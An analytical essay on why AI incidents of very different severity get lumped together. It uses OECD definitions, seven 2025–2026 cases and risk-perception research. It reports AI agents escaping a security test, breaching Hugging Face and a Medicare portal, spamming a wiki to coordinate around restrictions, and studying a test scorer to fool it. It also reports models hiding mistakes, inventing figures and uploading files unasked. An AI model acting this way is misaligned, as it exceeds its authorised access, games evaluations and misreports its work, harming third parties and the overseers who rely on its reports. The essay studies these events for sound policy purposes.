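# Why AI incidents of different severity are lumped together, and how severity tiers could separate them

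## What counts as an AI incident, with seven examples

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system caused or contributed to harm. Governments, companies and researchers gather reports of these events to learn what goes wrong and decide how to respond. The events often have little in common beyond the technology. In the spring of 2026, AI agents (programs in which a language model carries out a many-step task by itself) filled a nearly abandoned German wiki with thousands of posts, and its moderator spent weeks of evenings deleting them. In September 2025, the AI company Anthropic discovered that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using Anthropic's coding tool to break into companies and government agencies. Each counts as one incident in a tally.

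The wiki case is a low-harm intrusion, meaning that an AI system entered or disrupted someone else's system and did little lasting damage. The spying is misuse, meaning that people deliberately used an AI system to do harm. A count that combines the two is of little use for judging whether AI is becoming more dangerous. A regulator with a small staff also has to decide which one to investigate this week, and a company has to decide which one is urgent enough to alert its chief executive immediately.

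Intent matters as well as damage. Spies wanted to spy long before AI existed, but nobody at OpenAI, the company whose agents turned up on the wiki, seems to have wanted them there. A safety researcher could reasonably worry more about that than about one more hacking group. Weighing that argument requires knowing what happened in each case and which of its features are causing the alarm.

### The OECD's definitions

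*Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) provides a shared vocabulary. It is a paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies that often drafts common terms for its members' laws. The paper draws on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments, and starts by distinguishing actual harm from potential harm.

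An AI incident, in their definition, is an event, a circumstance or a series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these harms:

- injury to people or harm to their health, which includes mental health
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
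- harm to property, communities or the environment

The paper's notes define these headings broadly. Harm to property includes financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation. "Use" covers uses the maker never intended, including deliberate misuse. Interactions between several AI agents also count.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not done so. Under the OECD's scheme, hazards include near misses, which are events that would have caused harm had chance or a last safeguard not prevented it. Hazards also include standing risks, such as a flaw in a system's design that nobody has yet triggered. Some databases count near misses as incidents, so two totals of "AI incidents" may cover different things.

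A serious AI incident is an incident that causes death or serious harm to health, seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, seriously violates rights, or seriously harms property, communities or the environment. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. A serious hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.

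This scheme sorts incidents almost entirely by the word "serious", which Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to define. Death is a clear threshold. "Irreversible" is fairly clear too, but it gives odd results. If an AI failure cut off a region's electricity for three days, it would not count as a serious disruption of infrastructure, because the power came back. It would have to qualify as serious harm to a community instead. Perset and Aranda set no threshold for harm to property or rights. They do usefully allow small incidents to accumulate into a serious one, so a million humiliating fake photographs can get a different label from a single one.

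The definition sets no minimum level of harm, and the OECD's own monitor of AI incidents in the news shows the effect. The monitor's entry on the wiki, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), lists the event as harm to property and disruption of a virtual community. In July 2026 OpenAI's models also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) again cites harm to property. AI software writes these summaries, the OECD does not treat them as its official view, and the wiki entry wrongly dates the event to 2024 instead of 2026. But a careful human reader applying the definition would also have put both events in the same class, even though an intrusion into a company's servers does much more harm to property than spam on a hobbyist site.

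### Realised harm, potential harm, intent and unasked action

Much of the confusion about these cases comes from running four separate facts together.

Realised harm is the damage an incident did to people, property, rights or institutions, including the cost of cleaning up. It does not include the access an intruder gained. Someone who gains an administrator's powers over a server can do great damage but may do none. Reports of AI break-ins tend to dwell on those powers because they make a better story. Access and harm both matter, and they belong in separate columns.

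Potential harm is the damage that the same failure could plausibly have done, or could do if repeated. Agents posting to a dormant wiki could not have done much worse than they did, since there was little there to ruin, but other agents behaving the same way on a site that people depend on could do considerable damage. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, similarly imagines the July break-in happening to a bank or a hospital. The comparison is fair, but any intrusion can be made to look severe by imagining a more important target. The OECD paper treats risk as a function of both probability and severity, which helps limit such claims. A claim about potential harm should name what would have had to be different for the worse outcome to happen, and how likely that difference was. The event was a near miss if one more click would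 have caused the worse outcome. If that outcome would have required another target, a more capable model and an absent security team, it is closer to a forecast.

An incident counts as misuse only if a person meant to do harm with the system. AI agents complicate this, because many of them now reason in text before they act, and their developers can read that text. In July, Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, suggested that the models might not even have regarded their work as cheating. The transcripts that OpenAI published a month later make that hard to maintain. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent notes that it is attacking a third party, calls this "arguably unauthorized", and then cites the goal of finding a solution. The agent had some kind of awareness that the action was out of bounds.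 But Forlini's July article has evidence against a desire to cause damage. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who studied the logs, found that the agent had issued every destructive command to the company's cloud services only as a simulation. It seems best to reserve "intent" for people and to record what the agent did against instructions under its own heading.

An unintended model action is something an AI system does that its developer or user did not ask for or authorise. Usually people did ask for the goal, but not for the means the system used. For example, OpenAI wanted its models to solve hacking exercises, and the models went outside the exercise to do it. Such behaviour can cause hardly any harm. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) lists models that hid their mistakes, invented earnings figures they could not find, and uploaded users' files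 to public hosting sites without asking. None of these resembles a break-in at another company, but OpenAI disclosed them because the models had acted on their own, and it said it favoured openness even when an incident's significance was uncertain.

Misuse is slightly awkward to classify under this last distinction. When a criminal asks a model for something its developer forbids and the model complies, the developer has not authorised the action, but the user has requested it. It is clearest to record that the AI did as its user asked and that a safeguard, a barrier meant to prevent harm, failed. Otherwise every successful misuse would also count as an AI acting outside human control, and the distinction would be of no use.

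### The seven cases

The German wiki episode began in May 2026 with agents doing timed web searches. OpenAI's set-up was meant to let them read the internet but not write to it. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026), they found that they could post on DseWiki, a site for German-speaking programmers, and used it to trade answers and ways around their restrictions. Seetharaman and Satter (2026), in *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, put the edits at more than 15,000. The Nightingale Collective, the research group that discovered the activity, found about 18,000 posts across all the sites it examined and suspected agents of about 17,000 edits. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment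 disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Business Today (2026) reports that the site's moderator first noticed spam on June 2 and then spent tens of hours deleting pages one by one, every evening for six weeks, while the agents made backup pages to keep their channel open. Deletion reversed most of the damage, apart from the moderator's lost time. Seetharaman and Satter also report attempts to tamper with the site itself, which Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, regards as attempted hacking and OpenAI does not. The full extent is still unclear. Within a week Fortune (2026) was reporting more affected sites, and volunteers were still finding others when Axios published *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

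The Hugging Face breach happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI had set them very difficult security exercises on computers it believed were sealed off, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Agents reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face between July 9 and July 13, 2026. By OpenAI's account, they ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, obtained limited private data and acquired credentials for the company's internal messaging. Some also copied private test data into a public dataset. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board that week and that 700 of them joined the attack, most often to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. An internal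 research model carried out most of the attack. Hugging Face, the main victim, said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets its users download. When it published the disclosure on July 16, it had not finished checking whether the breach affected partners' or customers' data. Its staff rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the credentials, which ended the intruder's access but could not undo the copying of data. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, although OpenAI says that its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

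Outsiders can verify only part of what OpenAI has said about these two events. Forlini reports that the company did not learn until July 20, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. It then invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour over one week in July, but Greenblatt states that the extent of the security compromise was outside their remit. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, adds that the investigators had only a few days on site. OpenAI confirmed its role in the wiki event only after Reuters had published the story, and did not say in its statement when it had found out. The low figure for realised harm at Hugging Face therefore rests mainly on the word of the two companies. Their accounts agree, which gives the figure some support, but OpenAI caused the breach and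 Hugging Face has customers to reassure.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent working on a health research task (Health Tech World, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026) got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It went past blocks on the portal, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026), and opened both public and non-public files, as Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, ordered a forensic investigation and raised his "extreme concern" with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Much of the anger was about the delay in disclosure, which Albanese said had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes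 Off Script*, say that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach and then emailed an inbox for the general public. OpenAI later apologised for its handling of the matter. In November the Australian magazine Information Age reported that Albanese considered the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". These judgements are compatible because the first is about damage and the second about conduct. The government can repair the portal and tighten its access rules, but that does not undo the disclosure of files already read. How much harm was possible depends on what the non-public files contained, and a breach of a portal built to publish statistics is less alarming than a breach of patients' records.

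In the visa case, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, filed 20 incomplete applications for US visas in a government system used to decide who may enter the country. An incomplete form cannot produce a visa. A consular officer has to decide on each application, and many applicants must attend an interview first. The likely harm is some staff time spent finding and discarding the entries, and an agency can undo the filings without much trouble. The assessment would change if the forms carried the details of real people, because those people would then have had false entries against their names in a government system. It would also change if someone had told Claude to submit forms to the real site, because doing a requested job badly is a different failure from filing forms unasked.

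GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for the group behind the espionage campaign of September 2025. Anthropic (2025), in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, attributed it with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The operators used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software, against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at only a few decision points in each operation. Claude did what the operators asked after they deceived it about the purpose, but it overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, which the operators then had to check. The victims were the organisations that lost information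 and anyone that information concerned. Anthropic closed the accounts and notified the organisations it had identified, which could prevent further thefts but not undo earlier ones. Anthropic did not name the victims or describe what the group took, and some security specialists complained that the report lacked the technical evidence they would need to check its account. The realised harm was almost certainly greater than on the wiki, but it is harder to measure because the wiki edits all left a public trace.

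The sexualised images that Grok produced are a case of misuse by very many people, with no hacking or escaped agent involved. Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the AI model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of women so that they appeared in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok complied, often in public replies that the women themselves could see. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The group did not examine the requests behind the images, so the total mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures that Grok invented from a description. The number of people depicted without their consent is therefore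 unknown, though even a small fraction of 3 million would mean a great many victims. X first restricted image generation to paying users and later said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. It can also delete posts, but not the copies that others have saved. The images were made because users asked for something degrading and a safeguard that should have refused them was weak or missing.

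The last case caused no reported physical damage. In September 2026 CNN reported that an intelligence report prepared with the help of AI had nearly led to US military action. If the report misled its readers, this was a near miss, and in the OECD's terms a serious hazard, because the plausible outcome included deaths. There was little to undo, but an attack would have been irreversible. Classifying the case properly depends on how much the AI contributed and what stopped the action. A model that invented a fact would have contributed more to the error than one that tidied up an analyst's mistaken prose. If a reviewer whose job is to test such reports caught the problem, then a safeguard worked, though perhaps late. If somebody noticed it by chance, a similar problem in the next report could be missed.

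The table compares the seven cases on the four distinctions. "Intent" refers to whether people meant to do harm, and "unasked" to whether the AI went beyond what its users or testers asked for.

| Case | Realised harm | Potential harm | Human intent to harm | Did the AI act unasked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | Tens of hours of a moderator's time; a site full of spam | Small on this site; larger if agents do the same where people depend on the content | None apparent | Yes. It wrote to a site when OpenAI meant it only to read |
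| Hugging Face | Limited private data taken; servers to rebuild and credentials to replace | Wider theft, or tampering with models that many developers download | None apparent | Yes. It left the test and attacked another company |
| Australian Medicare portal | Access to non-public files; the cost of an investigation | Exposure of sensitive government data, depending on what the files held | None apparent | Yes. It had a research task and went past the portal's blocks |
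| US visa applications | Probably clerical work | False records about real people; a clogged system if repeated on a large scale | None apparent | Depends on whether the task included submitting real forms |
| GTG-1002 | Intrusions at a small number of about 30 targets | Theft of state and commercial secrets from many more | Yes, by a group Anthropic linked to the Chinese state | No. It followed the operators' requests |
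| Grok images | Sexualised images of real people, including apparent children, in unknown numbers | Further spread, harassment and extortion | Yes, by many of the users | No. It made what users requested |
| Intelligence report | No military action followed | Deaths and a wider conflict | None apparent | No sign of it. People used it to help prepare the report |

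## Why people judge unlike incidents alike

The seven cases are easy to tell apart in a table, but hardly anyone hears about them side by side. The news came weeks or months apart, each time as a story about an AI and something alarming, and readers had little to compare it to when deciding how worried to be. Psychologists have studied such judgements since the 1970s, mostly using nuclear power, oil spills and imaginary job applicants. Their results give several reasons to expect people to be similarly alarmed by a spammed wiki and a state's spying campaign. There is less evidence on whether the public reacts to AI incidents this way.

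### Dread, unfamiliarity and signal value

Experts' ratings of a technology's risk closely follow the number of people it kills in a year, but lay people's ratings do not, as the psychologist Paul Slovic explained in *Perception of risk* (1987). In the surveys he drew on, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. Lay people's estimates of annual deaths are roughly in line with the technical ones, so the gap arises because they consider something other than deaths when they judge risk, not because they are ignorant of the death tolls.

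To find out what shapes people's judgments of risk, researchers asked them to score dozens of hazards on qualities such as whether those exposed had a choice, whether scientists understand the danger, and whether one accident could kill many people at once. Many of the scores were correlated, and factor analysis, a statistical method for grouping correlated variables, reduced most of them to two dimensions. A hazard is high on "dread" if people think it is uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and unfair in whom it hurts. It is high on the "unknown" dimension if it is new, hard to observe and slow to show its effects. Dread was the stronger predictor of how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

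Slovic used the two dimensions to explain why some small accidents have huge consequences. An accident's signal value is how much it seems to reveal about the chance of similar or worse accidents. A train crash that kills many people has little signal value because everybody already knows that trains sometimes crash, while a minor accident at a nuclear reactor has a great deal. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 killed nobody, yet it led to stricter regulation, stronger public opposition and large costs for the nuclear industry.

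The Hugging Face breach looks like an accident of the same kind as Three Mile Island. AI agents that leave a test and attack another company are new, hard to observe and, in many people's eyes, hard to control. Slovic's account predicts that the breach would cause more alarm than the theft of limited data normally does, and more than if a human gang had taken the same files. It also predicts more alarm than over the Grok images, which hurt far more people but in a familiar way. Dread therefore leads people to rank incidents by a quality other than harm, so an event that did little damage can end up beside or above one that did a lot.

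However, this evidence applies only indirectly to AI incidents. The people in these surveys mostly rated whole technologies. They did not compare individual accidents with different tolls, which someone following AI news has to do.

### Why large numbers make so little difference

In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and other economists asked shoppers at malls what they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. Some shoppers read that 2,000 birds were dying, others 20,000 and others 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. This is an example of scope insensitivity, which means that people's reactions to a problem tend to change little with its size. A common explanation is that people picture a single exhausted bird with oil on its feathers and base their answer on how that image makes them feel, which depends little on the number of birds.

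The bird study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Exxon paid for it after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when such surveys could raise the damages it owed. Respondents also read that the three numbers ranged from much less than 1% to about 2% of all the birds, so they could reasonably have regarded all three as small. And someone with $80 to spare cannot offer $8,000, however many birds are dying. The economist Richard Carson, who defends such surveys, pointed in *Contingent Valuation Surveys* to over 30 tests with separate groups of respondents, and in his reading most of them show people offering more to fix a bigger problem. It seems safest to conclude that people usually respond to scale, but far less than proportionally.

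Even that weaker conclusion matters for the Grok images, of which there were an estimated 3 million. One altered photograph of a real woman is enough to make most people angry, and scope insensitivity predicts that an estimate of 30,000 images would have made them nearly as angry as 3 million did. Scope insensitivity also makes small incidents look bigger. If a story about an AI leaking files has one sympathetic victim, readers may react much as they would to a leak with ten thousand victims.

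### Judging one incident at a time

People judge unlike incidents alike partly because a number means little to someone who does not know what range it comes from. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students in Chicago what salary they would pay a hypothetical programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 programs in KY and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written only 10 but had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both candidates offered slightly more to the experienced one, $33,200 on average against $31,200. Students who saw only one candidate offered an average of $32,700 to the one with high grades and $26,800 to the experienced one. They could tell that 4.9 was an excellent grade average, but not whether 70 programs was a lot.

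Hsee uses "evaluability" to mean how easily someone can tell whether a value is good or bad without a comparison. When people judge one thing at a time, they rely almost entirely on the qualities that are easy to evaluate. When they see two things together, they can also compare them on the harder qualities. Yes-or-no qualities tend to be easy to evaluate alone, because people know which answer is worse.

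*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports a later experiment that bears closely on severity scales. In it, 294 students rated the potential of a university applicant from a foreign country. Each student saw a single score on an unfamiliar test, and different groups received different background information. The table gives the average ratings, from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good).

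| What the students knew about the test | Score of 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average score, 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst and best scores, 1,100 and 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Without background information, students gave the worst and best possible scores about the same rating. Knowing the average led students to sort applicants into a low group and a high group, with no reliable difference within either group. Only students who knew both ends of the range gave all four scores reliably different ratings. In a separate experiment with 202 students and two CD players, Hsee eliminated a reversal like the one in the hiring study by stating the range of an obscure measure of sound quality.

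Very few readers know whether about 30 targets is a lot for a spying campaign like GTG-1002's. They can evaluate the yes-or-no fact that an AI broke into other people's computers, which is also more or less true of the German wiki incident. The wiki incident involved more than 15,000 edits, which sounds much bigger than 30 targets. Hsee's hypothesis predicts that someone who reads the two stories months apart will rate them much closer together than someone who reads them side by side. Judging by the students who knew only the average, a scheme with a single dividing line, such as the OECD's word "serious", would probably lead people to sort incidents into two groups and lose the differences within each.

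Real readers differ somewhat from Hsee's students because they remember some earlier stories and compare new ones with them. But comparison does not always improve judgment. When people see two incidents side by side, a difference such as the number of files taken can look important just because it stands out. In *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that the experiments leave open whether either way of judging, separately or side by side, is reliable.

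### Generalising from one AI to all of them

The mechanisms so far would apply to any kind of accident. People also seem to have a more machine-specific habit of treating one machine's failure as evidence about the others.

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments on this, with 3,724 participants. In one, people read a news article about a woman with cerebral palsy whose home care the state of Arkansas had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half read that a person had. The first group then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm working for Kentucky was to get such calculations wrong, and the second group rated the same for another person. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Two more experiments with different articles found gaps of about the same size, one in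 a sample representative of the US population and the other among people who worked or had trained in technology. In a later experiment, people who scored well on a quiz about AI generalised just as much as people who scored badly.

Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people regard algorithms as more alike than people are. Participants rated the similarity of algorithms at 5.60 out of 7 and that of people at 4.46. To try to change that belief, the researchers told some participants that different states used different contractors and that the algorithms had very little in common. This information reduced the gap between algorithm and person from 0.89 points to 0.19, which was no longer statistically significant. The gap also disappeared when the second algorithm only made a first calculation and a person made the final decision.

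These effects are modest, usually between half a point and a point on a seven-point scale, and they may not be mistakes. Two states can buy the same software but employ different staff, so it is sensible to infer more about Kentucky's algorithm from Arkansas's algorithm than about Kentucky's staff from Arkansas's staff. The participants also changed their minds when they learned that the systems were different, as reasonable people should.

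Moral judgements of one AI also spread to others. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), people read about an AI or human office assistant who either followed the normal procedure or deliberately installed malicious software on company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind. In the first of two experiments, with 720 people, the sabotage lowered opinions of assistants in general, with no reliable difference between AI and human assistants. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, and the questions were about "AIs" and "humans" in general. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating of how prone AIs are to immoral acts was 3.61 after the sabotage and 2.51 without it. The rating for humans barely changed, at 4.15 after the sabotage and 4.05 without it.

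Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but their results can also be read more mildly. People started with a better opinion of AIs than of humans and lost some of it after reading about the AI's sabotage, but they still rated AIs as less prone to immorality. People also have long experience of humanity, so they learn very little about it from one more bad human, whereas most of them know far less about AIs.

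In the visa case, this research predicts that news of Claude's incomplete applications would make people warier of other companies' AI in other government offices, such as one that calculates benefits. That wariness could discourage people from using those services. In another experiment by Longoni and colleagues, people who read about an algorithm's errors said they would be less likely to apply for disability benefits in a state that used one, compared with people who had read about a human's errors. Of all the mechanisms here, this one comes closest to literal lumping, because a reader who thinks of Claude, Grok and OpenAI's agents as versions of one thing called AI will attribute all their incidents to that one thing.

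### How alarm spreads from person to person

In 1988 Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed a framework, the social amplification of risk, to explain why events with minor physical consequences sometimes cause great public concern and severe social effects. In their account, most people never experience an event directly and learn of it through scientists, reporters, campaigners, officials and friends. Each of these selects some details and adds an interpretation, so the message can grow stronger or weaker along the way. In response to the message they receive, people may stop buying a product, sue its maker or demand a law. These actions become news themselves and can affect companies unconnected to the original event.

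The Australian Medicare breach fits this account well. The prime minister's forensic investigation and his complaint to OpenAI's chief executive each gave reporters something new to cover, even though he came to consider the breach's direct effects minor. It is hard to imagine him taking either step if a bored student had got into the same statistics portal. Kasperson's framework also allows for weakening, and the German wiki is an example. Hardly anybody except its moderator noticed the spam, and people became alarmed only when Reuters reported who was responsible.

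The framework's main weakness is that it can explain both a loud reaction and a quiet one, which makes it hard to refute. It does make a testable prediction that the size of the reaction depends more on who passes on the news, and how, than on the damage. If OpenAI had promptly told the right Australian office about the breach, the reaction should have been much smaller, even with the same files exposed.

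In 1999, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described a more specific process, the availability cascade. It starts with the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. People who know little about a danger also take other people's apparent concern as evidence of it, and when they repeat that concern, others take it as further evidence. Those with doubts may keep quiet so as not to seem callous or foolish. This talk makes the examples even easier to remember, and the process continues. Campaigners, companies and politicians can start a cascade deliberately by publicising a vivid example. Kuran and Sunstein relied on histories of particular scares, such as the one over chemical waste at Love Canal in New York State, and people still dispute how dangerous some of those hazards were.

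The discovery of the wiki could lead to a cascade. Volunteers went looking for other sites where agents had posted, and each find gave readers another example to remember. Kuran and Sunstein's account predicts that each report will raise people's estimates of how often agents misbehave, even if all the posts date from the same few weeks. It also predicts that people will neglect the intelligence report that nearly led to military action. That case is hard to keep in mind because there is no victim to interview and no public trail to search, even though its worst possible outcome was much worse than anything that could have happened on the wiki.

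### What polls and experiments show about AI

Most Americans are worried about AI. In October 2026, 64% said it was developing too fast, according to AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). In September, nearly three in four said technology firms were not doing enough to prevent harm, as reported in International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

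The timing of the polls does not allow much confidence that the summer's breaches caused the public's distrust of AI. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), published in March, had already found low trust in AI and more concern than excitement. A better baseline comes from Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which about 1,300 adults answered the same core questions in February and March and again between June 16 and July 19. The second round closed the day before OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, so respondents could not have been reacting to that news, even though the round appears to straddle the attack itself.

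Other results count against the idea that people lump all AI risks together. The same September poll by Quinnipiac found Americans much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity, so they do distinguish misuse from a system acting by itself. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), Americans gave three main reasons, in their own words, for thinking AI unsafe: it produces inaccurate information, bad actors can misuse it, and there is too little control and regulation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found moderate views about what to do, with Americans wanting to slow the development of AI but not to stop it.

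Opinion also varies by party. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Both groups had the same incidents to react to, so something else must explain the difference. Kasperson would probably look first at where each group gets its news.

The most direct evidence of how people react to a particular breach comes from focus groups that the message-testing firm Engagious held with conservative and liberal men and women (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). In late July, participants heard a script that argued for AI regulation and cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August,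 Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had seemed speculative in July now seemed plausible, and people brought up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

This is an example of signal value. Engagious describes the breach as "actual harm", but the harm was limited, so people were evidently affected by what the breach suggested about the future. The result calls for some caution because focus groups are small and do not represent the public, and Engagious was looking for messages that persuade. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for instance by acknowledging that AI risk sounds like science fiction, so the Hugging Face story may not explain the whole result. Most participants had not heard of the story, which also weakens any theory that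 the breaches caused the national mood.

None of these polls or experiments asked people to compare the actual incidents, so they do not directly test whether people lump them together. The closest evidence is an experiment on self-driving cars by Hong, which Manoli and colleagues describe. In it, 248 people read about accidents in which the victim either survived or died. They blamed the self-driving car more than a human driver in both cases, but they blamed it more when the accident was worse. People can evidently tell a death from an injury, even when a machine is at fault. Finer differences, such as between a case involving limited private data and a large theft, may be harder to judge.

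A direct test would be inexpensive. Researchers could describe the wiki, the Hugging Face breach and GTG-1002 to separate groups, ask each group how serious its incident was and how governments should respond, and have another group rate all three together. If the separate groups gave similar ratings and the combined group did not, evaluability would explain much of the lumping. If even the combined group rated the three alike, the cause would have to be something else, perhaps a belief that all three reveal the same danger. If the separate groups gave clearly different ratings, the premise that people judge unlike incidents alike would be wrong, at least for these incidents.

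### When alarm at a harmless event is reasonable

These reactions can be reasonable, because the damage an event did is often the wrong measure of how much to worry about it. If an engineer finds a crack in an aircraft's wing after a safe landing, the sensible response is to inspect every aircraft of that model, even though no one was hurt. Slovic himself thought the public's idea of risk included legitimate concerns that experts' death counts left out.

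Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a company's agents have a general tendency to break through restrictions when that would help them finish a task. Suppose also that an event like the July breach is eight times as likely if they have this tendency as if they do not. The odds of the tendency were 1 to 9 before the breach and are 8 to 9 after it, so the regulator should now put the chance at about 47%. The amount of data stolen does not enter the calculation, so a break-in that took nothing could justify the same change of mind.

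There is some evidence for a shared cause. The agents on the wiki, at Hugging Face and in the Medicare portal all came from OpenAI, and all went past restrictions to complete legitimate tasks. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a Reuters report from July about another OpenAI agent, which left notes on how agents could free themselves from the company's internal constraints. Reuters could not establish whether this was connected to the breach. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, argues that the attack should make all companies rethink how they secure their agents, which assumes that the cause is not limited to OpenAI.

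The right response depends on what the shared cause is. In Amanpour and Company's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that headlines about machines going rogue are misleading and distract from the real problem. If the main fault was a badly sealed test, other companies should check their tests, and people who use AI agents at work have learned little about their own risk. If the fault lies in how the models learn to pursue goals, the same behaviour could appear in ordinary products, and a strong reaction to the wiki spam was justified.

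Either way, the argument covers only incidents that share the cause. GTG-1002's operators and Grok's users got what they asked for, so the July breach is poor evidence about either. The argument therefore justifies reacting strongly to some harmless events, but not treating all seven cases alike. It makes telling them apart more important, because somebody has to find out which ones share a cause. People also should not count the same evidence several times. If one flaw in one model produced the wiki spam, the Hugging Face breach and the Medicare breach, the second and third events are weaker confirmation than if they had come from unrelated systems.

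Distrust is the other good reason for alarm. Someone who remembers who vouched for the low damage at Hugging Face, and how late Australia heard about the Medicare breach, can reasonably assume that an incident described as "limited" was at least that bad and may have been worse. The Americans who think technology firms do too little to prevent harm have grounds for thinking so.

But an AI company may also have reasons to exaggerate, since describing how much its model did for a team of spies makes the model look capable. Doubts about a company's account are a reason to be less certain how bad an incident was and to want an investigator with no stake in the answer, but they are not evidence that the worst version is true.

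## How headlines and incident counts hide severity

Most people learn of an AI incident from a headline or from a total that includes it. Either can be accurate and still leave even a reader with good judgement with little idea of how much damage the incident did.

### What the word "rogue" covers

*Scientific American* ran two articles about the Hugging Face breach on July 22, 2026. Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, wrote that the agent "ran amok" during a security test. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, asked specialists whether "rogue" was the right word. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, thought not, because the agent had done what OpenAI asked and simply cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word fitted if it meant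 behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended. They disagreed about control, and a reader could side with either without knowing what the agent took. The article doesn't mention that the known damage was limited until the 11th of its 14 paragraphs. There was some reason not to lead with that, since Hugging Face was still checking whether the breach had affected customers' data.

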